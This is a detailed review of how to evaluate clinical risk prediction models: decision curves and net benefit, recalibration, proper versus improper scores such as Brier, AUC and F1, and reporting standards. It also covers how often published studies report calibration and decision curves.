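*Prospective multi institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) tested two calculators on 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. Of these, 867 (40.7%) had cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator had an AUC of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.69) and the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial calculator had an AUC of 0.61 (0.59 to 0.64), so choosing by AUC would have favoured Sunnybrook.

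In the decision curve analysis, neither calculator did better than a biopsy for every man unless the risk threshold was above about 30%. Few men would require a cancer risk of at least 30% before agreeing to a biopsy, so for most of them the choice of calculator did not matter.

Miscalibration was part of the cause. According to Van Calster and Vickers, Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below the prevalence, PCPT overestimated risk above it, and each was harmful in part of the range where it was miscalibrated.

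But better calibration would not have helped much at low thresholds. To beat a biopsy for all at a 10% threshold, a calculator has to pick out a group of men in which fewer than one in ten has cancer, from a population in which four in ten do. The table shows how many men a perfectly calibrated calculator with an AUC of 0.67 could spare, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread:

| Threshold | Men spared a biopsy, per 1,000 |
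|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 30% | 250 |

The men in the study had already been referred for biopsy, so the result is weak evidence about men whom no doctor has yet examined. The pattern recurred in a multi-ethnic cohort described in *A comparative effectiveness analysis of the PBCG vs. PCPT risks calculators*, this time with clinically significant cancer as the event. Neither PCPT nor a newer calculator from the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group (PBCG) had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man at thresholds below 25%. At every threshold, the PBCG calculator had the higher net benefit among white men, and PCPT did among men who were neither white nor Black.

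### When a modest AUC is enough

A model with a modest AUC can be useful if the threshold lies where its predictions are spread out. Suppose 20% of people have the event, the threshold is 20%, and a calibrated model has an AUC of only 0.69. With the same bell curves as before, it catches 64% of the events and wrongly flags 36% of people without one, for a net benefit of 0.055.

Both defaults have a net benefit of zero here because the threshold equals the prevalence, which is always where a calibrated model's advantage over the better default is greatest. The screening system with an AUC of 0.93 could reach a net benefit of only 0.006 at the same threshold, even with its cut-off set correctly, because only 2% of the people it screened had the event.

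*Predictive value of routine ultrasound indicators in the second trimester* reports an AUC of 0.692 for a model that predicts gestational diabetes, which develops in pregnancy, from routine ultrasound measurements. The model had a higher net benefit than both defaults at thresholds from 10% to 30%. The investigators suggest that it might help some low-risk women avoid a glucose tolerance test, but they advise against using it as a screening test on its own because its AUC is below 0.70. That is a weak reason given their own decision curve, and the model's performance on new patients would be a better basis for that decision.

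The review *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* compared 21 externally validated models and found that the model with the highest AUC (0.913) was useful only at thresholds from 20% to 30%. A model from an English cohort of more than 1.2 million people had a lower AUC (0.853) but a net benefit above 0.04 at thresholds from 15% to 45%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models came from different populations and the maximum net benefit depends on prevalence.

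### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. The usual method works on the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and replaces each predicted risk $p$ with a new one, $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing $a$ alone corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average, while changing $b$ corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. In the screening example, the miscalibrated model predicted a 20% risk for people whose risk was 3%, which overstates their odds by a factor of about 7.7. If it overstates everyone's odds by the same factor, setting $a$ to −2.04 and leaving $b$ at 1 fully corrects the predictions. A clinic with a cut-off of 20% would then flag 91 people with the event and 122 without, and the net benefit would rise from −0.0085 to 0.006.

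Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks cases, so the ranking limits the net benefit recalibration can achieve. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose drawing this limit on the decision curve. For each threshold, they calculate the net benefit at every possible cut-off and plot the highest value. The gap between this upper line and the model's own curve shows how much net benefit recalibration could add. If the upper line is barely above the defaults of treating everyone or no one, the model needs better inputs. The upper line is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the best cut-off for the data at hand, which nobody knows in advance.

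Investigators should check whether miscalibration is reducing a model's net benefit even when the model beats both defaults. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues describe a miscalibrated model that did so, though recalibration could still have improved its net benefit substantially. They count that lost benefit as clinical harm too.

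Recalibration needs enough data from the new setting. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the average error and the spread, and at least 200 of each to draw a detailed calibration curve. If a model's inputs have different effects in the new population, adjusting $a$ and $b$ may not be enough. Investigators then have to re-estimate the weight of each input, which can also change how the model ranks cases.

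Researchers disagree somewhat about how readily to update a model. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on calibration, advise considering an update whenever a model is poorly calibrated. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, want investigators to find the cause first. In their hypothetical example, a cancer recurrence model developed at Hospital A is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If Hospital B recalibrates the model and then adopts Hospital A's grading, it would have been better off keeping the original model.

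The PCPT calculator shows why the cause of miscalibration matters. It overestimated high risks in the study by Nam and colleagues but underestimated risk in the cohorts of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest the underestimation may have arisen because doctors had gone from taking six tissue samples to taking twelve, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. Family history may also have contributed, because the trial behind the calculator recorded it for every man, whereas ordinary clinics tend to note it only when a relative's cancer was serious. Adjusting $a$ would not correct the family history problem, because the same entry in a patient's record means different things in the two settings.

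## Are other scores better when the right threshold is uncertain?

Decision curves often cross, so one model can be better for people with a 5% threshold and another for people with a 15% threshold. Many researchers then want a single number that summarizes the whole range, but statisticians disagree about which number to use.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. At the two conferences outside healthcare, accuracy was the most common measure, appearing in more than half of the papers that evaluated a yes-or-no classifier. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score or log loss, two proper scoring rules that the paper recommends.

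### Proper and improper scores

A score is proper if, on average, no wrong set of probabilities can beat the correct one. It is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities get the best average score, and semi-proper if some wrong ones do equally well. AUC is semi-proper, because dividing every probability by 100 doesn't change it. Net benefit is also semi-proper, because it depends only on which side of the threshold each prediction falls.

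The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was first used for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 and no event as 0. Lower is better. If a patient's true risk is $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $p=q$, so the score is strictly proper. The predictions for the ten sepsis patients have a Brier score of 0.20, and predicting 40% for every patient would give 0.24. Dividing the original predictions by 100 raises the score to 0.40.

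Log loss is also strictly proper. It averages $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. If an event occurs after a prediction of 1%, the log loss is 4.6, compared with 2.3 after a prediction of 10%. The squared errors are much closer together, at 0.98 and 0.81.

Accuracy is improper at most thresholds, meaning that a wrong model can score higher than the correct one. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 30%, and their doctor treats anyone with a risk of at least 10%. A model that predicts 30% flags all of them and classifies 30 correctly. A model that wrongly predicts 5% flags nobody and classifies 70 correctly. The wrong model has the higher accuracy, but its net benefit is 0, compared with 0.3 − 0.7/9 = 0.222 for the correct one.

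When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the probabilities moved closer to the truth and every strictly proper score improved. But accuracy and most other summary measures of classification became markedly worse. F1, for example, fell from 0.82 to about 0.76.

### F1 and the precision-recall area

F1 combines PPV (precision) and sensitivity (recall) in one figure:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

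Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compared F1 with net benefit for four invented cancer tests at a prevalence of 20%. They assumed that clinicians would do 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer, which corresponds to thresholds of 5% to 10%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit, t = 5% | Net benefit, t = 10% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
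| 60% | 90% | 0.116 | 0.111 | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.163 | 0.144 | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.169 | 0.146 | 48% |
| 99% | 47% | 0.176 | 0.151 | 48% |

F1 ranks the tests in nearly the reverse order. Among 10,000 people, the test with 99% sensitivity finds 780 more cancers than the test with 60% sensitivity and leads to 4,220 more biopsies. That is 5.4 extra biopsies for each extra cancer found, well within what these clinicians would accept.

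F1 has a more general version, with a weight $\beta$ that can make recall count for more. A weight of 3 ranks the tests correctly in this example. But if the prevalence drops to 12.5%, that weight still puts the 99% test first, although it now takes about 11 extra biopsies to find each cancer that the 90% test would miss. Someone with a 10% threshold should not accept that many. The right $\beta$ changes with prevalence, so nobody can choose it in advance, whereas a threshold depends only on the harms and benefits of acting.

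The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every cut-off, shares F1's defect of leaving out true negatives, and it also depends on the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues see no decision-analytic basis for using either measure in medicine. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where there may be no sensible way to count true negatives.

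### Regret as a common scale

Flores and colleagues compare these scores by means of regret, the average cost of a model's errors compared with perfect decisions. Let a false positive cost $t$ and a false negative cost $1-t$, so that their ratio is the same as in net benefit. Then

$$R(t)=t\cdot\frac{FP}{n}+(1-t)\cdot\frac{FN}{n}$$

The share of true positives is the prevalence minus the share of false negatives. Substituting this into the formula for net benefit gives

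$$\text{Net benefit}=\pi-\frac{R(t)}{1-t}$$

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had 164 false positives and 20 false negatives among 894 women, for a regret of 0.0385. Dividing the regret by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the prevalence, 0.4855, gives a net benefit of 0.443.

At $t=0.5$, the threshold that accuracy implies, regret is half the error rate, so accuracy equals $1-2R(0.5)$.

The Brier score covers every threshold. Take a patient who develops sepsis after a predicted risk of 60%. Doctors with thresholds above 60% would leave this patient untreated, at a cost of $1-t$. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

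$$\int_{0.6}^{1}(1-t)\,dt=0.08$$

This is half the squared error of $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. The same relation holds for patients without the event, so the Brier score is twice the regret averaged over all thresholds with equal weight. Log loss also averages regret, but weights each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most.

### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC can also be written as an average of regret, and the statistician David Hand objects to the weights in that average. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that they come from the model's own scores. For a calibrated model,

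$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac{\bar R}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the regret averaged over thresholds equal to the model's own predictions, one for each case.

The screening system from the previous section shows how odd this is. In its simplified form, it gave 11.4% of people a risk of 14% and everyone else a risk of 0.45%, and its AUC was 0.85. The formula uses the regret at only two thresholds, 0.0044 at 0.45% and 0.0172 at 14%. Weighting these regrets by 88.6% and 11.4% gives 0.0059, and 1 − 0.0059/0.0392 is 0.85. For a rival model with predictions of 1% and 40%, the formula would use thresholds of 1% and 40% instead.

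How bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy doesn't depend on which model a hospital buys. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

Hand's alternative to AUC, the H measure, weights the relative costs of the two kinds of error in the same way for every model. The default weights are highest for equal costs and fall to zero at the extremes. Hand rejected uniform weights because they treat equal costs as no more likely than one error costing a billion times as much as the other. He advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own weights and report the default result as well. The default suits medicine poorly, since only about 10% of its weight falls on thresholds between 5% and 20%, the range for prostate biopsy. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification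 performance* (2012) repeats the criticism of AUC and revisits the choice of weights.

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's algebra but not his assumption that users always find the best cut-off for their costs. They assume instead that all cost ratios are equally likely and that the user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the cut-off. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model.

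This interpretation makes AUC coherent, but it assumes a user who sets the cut-off without considering the costs. If the costs and the prevalence are combined into one number, and all its values are equally likely, the expected loss is $(1-\text{AUC})/2+1/4$. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25. Hand's objection still applies to a clinic that sets its cut-off to match its threshold. Flach and colleagues point out that the objection doesn't affect AUC as a measure of ranking.

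### The quarrel over the Brier score

The Brier score uses the same weights for every model, but those weights may be wrong. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is relatively harmless, and missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so a surgeon wants high sensitivity.

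| Test | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 95% | 0.725 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 50% | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.169 |

The Brier score is better for the test that misses half the cases than for the sensitive test. Part of the gap arises because the calculation treats a positive result as a 100% risk and a negative result as 0%. Using the actual risk in each group brings the scores closer, to 0.117 and 0.139, but the order is the same. In the original calculation, assuming that nobody has the disease scores 0.20, which is also better than the sensitive test's 0.41.

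Assel and colleagues blame the Brier score's dependence on prevalence, but regret gives a more exact explanation. The two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, with the sensitive one better below it and the specific one above it. Four fifths of all thresholds lie above 20%, and the Brier score gives each of them as much weight as the few a surgeon might hold. Flores and colleagues likewise read the criticism as an objection to averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider plausible.

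The same problem can arise with a single patient. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses an example in which the true risk is 10% and two models predict 0% and 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the prediction of 0% scores better. But a doctor with a 5% threshold should treat this patient, and only the prediction of 25% would lead to treatment.

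Assel and colleagues object to the Brier score only as a way to decide whether doctors should adopt a model. They have used it themselves in the early stages of building one.

### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues answer by restricting the average to thresholds between a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$, chosen by the same clinical reasoning as the range of a decision curve. They move any prediction below $a$ up to $a$ and any prediction above $b$ down to $b$, and treat the outcomes, 0 and 1, in the same way. If $\tilde p$ and $\tilde y$ are the adjusted values, then

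$$\text{Average regret}=\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum\left[(y-\tilde p)^2-(y-\tilde y)^2\right]$$

Suppose doctors' thresholds range from 5% to 20%. If a patient who has the event was given a prediction of 50%, that patient adds nothing to the sum, because all of those doctors would have treated them. If the prediction was 10%, the patient adds (0.81 − 0.64)/0.30 = 0.57, because doctors with thresholds between 10% and 20% would not have treated them. When Flores and colleagues reran the scenarios from the 2017 paper, the restricted score ranked the tests similarly to net benefit at a 5% threshold.

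They also tried it on a real disagreement about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen. An older standard sets the threshold at 1.66%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force sets it at 3%. They compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, two using logistic regression and two using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost models with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

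| Model | AUC | Brier score | Brier score restricted to 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost trained for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has the worst ordinary Brier score, but within the range that matters its score is about 18% lower than the others', and lower is better. Its advantage held under moderate changes to the limits of that range. A model built for a 2% threshold should do well near 2%, but a researcher who chose by AUC or the ordinary Brier score would have discarded it. The table compares the models only with one another, not with giving tamoxifen to every woman or to none, so it can't show whether any of them is worth using.

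### Why not simply average net benefit?

Flores and colleagues object to the seemingly simpler method of averaging a decision curve's height over the same range. They argue that the result has no clear meaning, because net benefit counts a true positive as 1 at every threshold. Two men may agree on how bad an untreated prostate cancer is but disagree about the side effects of treatment. The man who minds them more has a higher threshold, and he also gains less from a treatment he needs, since he suffers the side effects even then. Net benefit gives both men's true positives the same value, so an average adds up quantities in different units. Regret instead fixes the loss from an untreated cancer at 1 and lets the harm of treatment vary, which makes a needed treatment worth $1-t$.

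Millard and colleagues, who compared decision curves with cost curves, are less sure that regret solves the problem, because it assumes that the benefit of a correct treatment and the harm of a needless one always add up to the same total. For prostate biopsy, older men have fewer years of life to gain and a higher risk of complications, so the benefit falls as the harm rises, but not necessarily by the same amount.

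In other cases, the assumption behind net benefit could be the better one. Teriparatide, a drug for osteoporosis, prevents more fractures than the cheaper bisphosphonates and has a higher risk threshold. If its extra effectiveness and extra cost cancelled out, a true positive would be worth the same for both drugs. Millard and colleagues recommend working out the costs for the particular decision when combining thresholds.

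The choice between net benefit and regret matters more when the range of thresholds is wide. Apart from a constant, the two scores differ by a factor of $1-t$. Across the 1.66% to 3% range for tamoxifen, this factor falls only from 0.983 to 0.970, so the comparison would almost certainly give the same result with either score. Across the 5% to 40% range for ADNEX, it falls from 0.95 to 0.60, which could change which model scores better if two curves cross.

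### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists have their own plots for uncertain costs. A cost curve has the threshold on the horizontal axis and the loss, which is twice the regret in the version that Millard and colleagues use, on the vertical axis. Each cut-off appears as a straight line. In the ten-patient example, a cut-off of 0.40 produces one missed case and two false alarms, so its loss is

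$$2\,[0.1(1-t)+0.2t]=0.2+0.2t$$

Flagging everyone gives the line $1.2t$, and flagging no one gives $0.8(1-t)$. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each threshold. It corresponds to the upper line on a decision curve that shows the most recalibration could achieve, and it is optimistic for the same reason.

A Brier curve instead sets the cut-off equal to the threshold, as a decision curve does. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score. The area under the cost curve is the part of that score due to imperfect ranking, and the area between the two curves is the part due to miscalibration. For the ten patients, the score of 0.20 splits into about 0.13 from imperfect ranking and 0.07 from miscalibration, though with so few patients the second part overstates how much recalibration could improve the score.

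Millard and colleagues prove that, at any one threshold, the model with the lowest loss on a Brier curve also has the highest net benefit. At 10%, the ten-patient model has a loss of 0.10, so its net benefit is $0.4-0.10/(2\times0.9)\approx0.344$, as found earlier. Doctors can therefore use either a Brier curve or a decision curve to choose a model at a known threshold. The curves have different shapes, though, because a decision curve can fall without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, while the loss on a Brier curve stays between 0 and 2.

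Expected cost, another measure in this family, is a weighted sum of false negatives and false positives at the cut-off that makes the sum smallest. If a missed cancer counts as 9 and a needless operation as 1, the lowest expected cost for ADNEX is 0.35, at a cut-off of 6%, compared with 0.38 at the 10% cut-off. Because the cut-off is tuned to local data, expected cost doesn't show that ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women. Net benefit evaluates the model as a surgeon would use it, with its probabilities taken as given.

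### Training a model to maximise net benefit

If net benefit is what matters, developers could train models to maximise it directly. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, do this for points-based scores, in which each fact about a case adds or subtracts a small whole number. They search for the points that maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at chosen thresholds, minus a penalty for each fact used. An exact search becomes impractical on large data sets, so they use an approximate one there.

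On eight public data sets and a large set of credit records, Flores and colleagues report high net benefit, with ranking and calibration competitive with standard methods. It is unclear whether this kind of training is generally worth the trouble. They cite a 2022 study of fairness in healthcare models by Pfohl and others, which concluded that ordinary training followed by recalibration already maximises net benefit. A model trained on a few thresholds may also serve people badly if their threshold is different.

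### Which score for which situation

The choice depends mainly on what the researcher knows about the threshold and on whether each case can be decided separately.

| Situation | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The threshold is known | Net benefit or regret at that threshold |
| The threshold lies in a known range, and one model leads throughout | A decision curve or a Brier curve, with no averaging |
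| The threshold lies in a known range, and the curves cross | Regret averaged over that range, after checking the assumption about costs |
| Nobody has yet decided how to use the model | Brier score or log loss, with AUC and a calibration plot |
| A fixed number of cases can receive help | A measure of ranking, such as precision among the cases selected |
| Both kinds of error are equally bad | Accuracy |

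Brier scores are comparable only within one population. Hoessly notes that if everyone's true risk is 50%, even a perfect model has an expected score of 0.25, while a model for a rare disease can score close to zero by giving everyone the same low risk. A model's score is easier to interpret when it is divided by the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone, and the result is subtracted from 1. For the ten patients this gives 1 − 0.1985/0.24, or 17%. This measures the improvement over predicting the prevalence, but a hospital still needs net benefit at its own threshold to decide whether to act on the predictions.

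## What do the validation standards ask for, and do published studies comply?

A hospital that wants to know a model's net benefit at its own threshold usually depends on published studies. Three guidance documents describe what these studies should report. None is legally binding, and only one plainly recommends a measure of utility.

### Three documents with different force

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a medical prediction model. It replaces a 2015 checklist that dealt mainly with regression, and it also covers machine learning. Researchers who follow it justify their sample size, explain how they chose any threshold, describe how the test data differ from the development data, and report performance with confidence intervals. They also list the performance measures they used and explain why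 they chose them. The item on measures includes clinical utility only as a bracketed example, beside discrimination and calibration, so a paper that reported only an AUC could comply if it gave a reason. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for assessing papers on prediction models. It has 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it. The answers on testing lead to a rating for risk of bias, the risk that reported performance differs systematically from true performance. One question is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. A "no" is a warning sign but does not automatically lead to a high-risk rating.

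The firmest advice on utility comes from the STRATOS initiative, an international group that writes guidance on statistical methods. Its review of 32 measures is the one by Van Calster and colleagues that supplied the ADNEX figures, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (2025). It lists four items as "essential to report":

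- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for people with and without the event

The last plot shows details that a single number can't. For ADNEX, most benign tumours had very low predicted probabilities, while those for cancers varied widely.

| Document | What it governs | Measure of utility | Status |
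|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | What a paper discloses | Named as an example | Checklist, binding only where a journal insists on it |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the reported performance is believable | Named as an example in one question | Tool for reviewers |
| STRATOS guidance | Which measures to report | Recommended in most circumstances | Expert advice |

The three documents share six authors, including Van Calster, Collins and Moons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But both checklists went through several rounds of surveys, most with more than 100 respondents.

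### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less specific. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and welfare benefits, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Net benefit at a stated threshold would qualify, but the Act does not name it, and a provider could choose another metric.

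The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the probable benefits of a high-risk medical device outweigh its probable risks. Net benefit addresses much the same question, but the rule doesn't specify a statistic. For most AI devices, makers instead show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Moons and colleagues propose that regulators' clinical reviewers use PROBAST+AI when a company submits software built on a prediction model. They describe the current use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated".

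### Overfitting

A model fitted to a small data set picks up chance patterns along with the real ones, which statisticians call overfitting. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the extreme case of a model built from 20 variables of random numbers on 500 patients, 50 of whom have the event. When tested on the same 500 patients, the model will typically have an AUC of around 0.70, although its true AUC is 0.50.

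The error also affects the decision curve. If the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier examples, an AUC of 0.70 gives a net benefit of about 0.029 at a 10% threshold, where flagging everyone and flagging no one both give zero. But the model flags new patients at random, so 10% of those it flags have the event, and its real net benefit at that threshold is zero.

Researchers can correct for overfitting without collecting more data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the patients into ten groups, build the model on nine and use it to predict outcomes for the tenth. They repeat this until every patient has a prediction from a model built without their data, and then calculate net benefit from those predictions.

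The 2008 paper tests the correction with a four-variable model on 740 men who had a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. At a 25% threshold, the model's net benefit in the full data was 0.117. In samples with only 20 cancers each, net benefit averaged 0.130 before correction and 0.110 after repeated ten-fold cross-validation. In samples with 100 cancers, it was 0.122 before correction and 0.117 after. Vickers and his co-authors saw little need for a correction when there were more than 20 events per variable.

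Cross-validation works only if researchers repeat every step of development inside it. If they first use all the patients to pick variables and cross-validate only the final fit, the predictions for each held-out group draw on that group's own data. PROBAST+AI has separate questions about this and about other leaks between development and test data.

### External validation

Cross-validation estimates how a model will do on new patients from the same population. External validation tests the finished model on people from another place, time or setting. The patients there may be sicker, and the staff may measure or record things differently.

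*Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI models that predict sepsis after major abdominal surgery, gives examples of how AUC can change between internal testing and external data. One model's AUC fell from 0.892 to 0.782, and another's fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Two others, which had lower internal AUCs, hardly changed, going from 0.731 to 0.755 and from 0.738 to 0.730. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to choose between models on internal results.

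Van Calster and colleagues consider the calibration plot more important in external validation than in internal validation. Internal validation uses the same population as the development data, so they consider it enough to compare observed with expected events and check the spread of the predictions.

One successful external test is not enough to call a prediction model validated. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation" to "validation". Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug or device, which a company develops once but researchers can test many times.

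### Why case-control data inflate net benefit

A test on new patients can still mislead if the mix of patients is wrong. In a case-control study, researchers recruit one group with the disease and another without it, in whatever proportion is convenient. The prevalence in the data is then a product of the recruitment, and net benefit depends on it directly:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi-(1-\text{specificity})\cdot(1-\pi)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

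*Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi, 2025) describes a sepsis model built from routine blood counts. The investigators compared 53 intensive care patients who had sepsis with 104 outpatients who had no sign of infection. The model had an AUC of 0.941, a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 91.3%. About 34% of the participants had sepsis, whereas the investigators estimate that 5% to 15% of emergency patients with a suspected infection have it.

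They also expect the AUC to drop to between 0.70 and 0.79 in an emergency department, because telling sepsis from other acute illnesses is much harder than telling a critically ill patient from a stable outpatient. The table shows how each correction changes the net benefit at a 20% threshold. The last row assumes a calibrated model and normal distributions.

| Assumptions | Net benefit at t = 20% |
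|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence as in the study | 0.28 |
| Same sensitivity and specificity, prevalence 10% | 0.07 |
| AUC 0.75, prevalence 10% | 0.015 |

The study's figures therefore overstate the net benefit nearly twentyfold. Researchers can fix the first problem by using a realistic prevalence in the formula, but fixing the second requires different patients.

Agha and colleagues published a decision curve that shows a benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60%, but they report a calibration slope of −0.06 on their own data, where the ideal is 1. A decision curve drawn from predictions this badly calibrated would mean little at any prevalence. The investigators call the results preliminary and warn against clinical use.

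### How many studies comply

Four reviews counted both calibration checks and decision curves. They are *The predictive value of machine learning for the response to anti-TNF-α therapy*, on a drug treatment for Crohn's disease; *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*; *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*; and *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community using routine healthcare data*.

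| Subject | Reviewed | With calibration | With a decision curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to Crohn's disease treatment | 29 studies | 20 | 16 |
| Prediabetes | 26 studies | A minority | 3 |
| Prolonged opioid use after surgery | 35 estimates | 22 | 11 |
| Undiagnosed heart valve disease | 33 models | 11 | 1 |

Few studies do everything the standards ask for. In the Crohn's disease review, 10 of the 29 studies tested the model in more than one cohort and reported both calibration figures and the range of thresholds. In the opioid review, 5 of the 35 estimates came with external validation, calibration and a decision curve. Only one of the 26 prediabetes studies had an independent external validation, and the model ranked patients less well in that validation than in internal testing. External validation was more common for the heart valve models, at 21 of 33. *Before Sepsis Strikes* found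 strictly independent testing in 15 of 45 studies and an explicit calibration analysis in 9.

Ratings for risk of bias are even worse. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, which used PROBAST+AI, rated 25 of 33 studies as high risk. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, which used the older PROBAST, rated only 7 of 1,417 assessments as low risk, and about 90% of the external validations did not report calibration. That review seems to have rated every test of every model separately, so one weak study could add many ratings to the total.

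These figures describe what researchers reported, and some may have done checks they left out. A high risk of bias means that readers can't trust the published figures, not that the model is bad.

### Errors in published decision curves

A published decision curve may not be informative. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019) systematically reviewed 50 articles and found that in 54% of them, the investigators had not chosen an appropriate range of thresholds. Among studies that corrected a model for overfitting, 61% did not make clear whether they had also corrected the decision curve. But 92% of the articles interpreted the curve correctly, and 81% clearly stated the clinical decision. One of the two reviewers invented the method, so they had some interest in finding it easy to understand.

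Two of the errors described in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (Vickers, 2023) mainly affect how the plot looks. Investigators leave too much blank space below a net benefit of zero, or they don't smooth out the jumps that chance produces in a small sample. Some statisticians disagree about smoothing and would rather show the data as they are.

The other five can change the conclusion:

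- not saying which decision the model is for
- showing thresholds that no reasonable person would hold
- choosing the threshold from the finished curve
- declaring success whatever the curve shows
- correcting the AUC for overfitting but not the net benefit

Vickers allows one exception to the first two. A model used to tell cancer patients how long they are likely to live informs many personal decisions, such as whether to retire, and no single range of thresholds fits them all.

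Some studies plot decision curves over implausibly wide ranges of thresholds. One of the Crohn's disease studies plotted thresholds from 5% to 95%, while the reviewers considered 10% to 50% reasonable for a change of drug. The only decision curve analysis in the heart valve review used thresholds from 1% to 99%, though hardly anyone would require a 99% risk before investigating a possible heart problem.

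*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy in type 2 diabetes patients* contains a subtler version of the third error. The investigators plotted thresholds from 0 to 1, found where the model's line crossed the lines for the two defaults, and took the interval between those points as the reasonable range. Any model that beats the defaults somewhere will appear useful throughout a range chosen this way, because the model's own results define the range.

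### Machine learning conferences

General machine learning research seldom considers what range of thresholds is reasonable, because the usual measures don't involve choosing a threshold based on harms. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from ICML, a large general conference; FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability; and CHIL, which covers health. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, where it appeared in over half of the relevant papers, and AUC came second. At CHIL, AUC was the most common. Fewer than 5% of papers used log loss.

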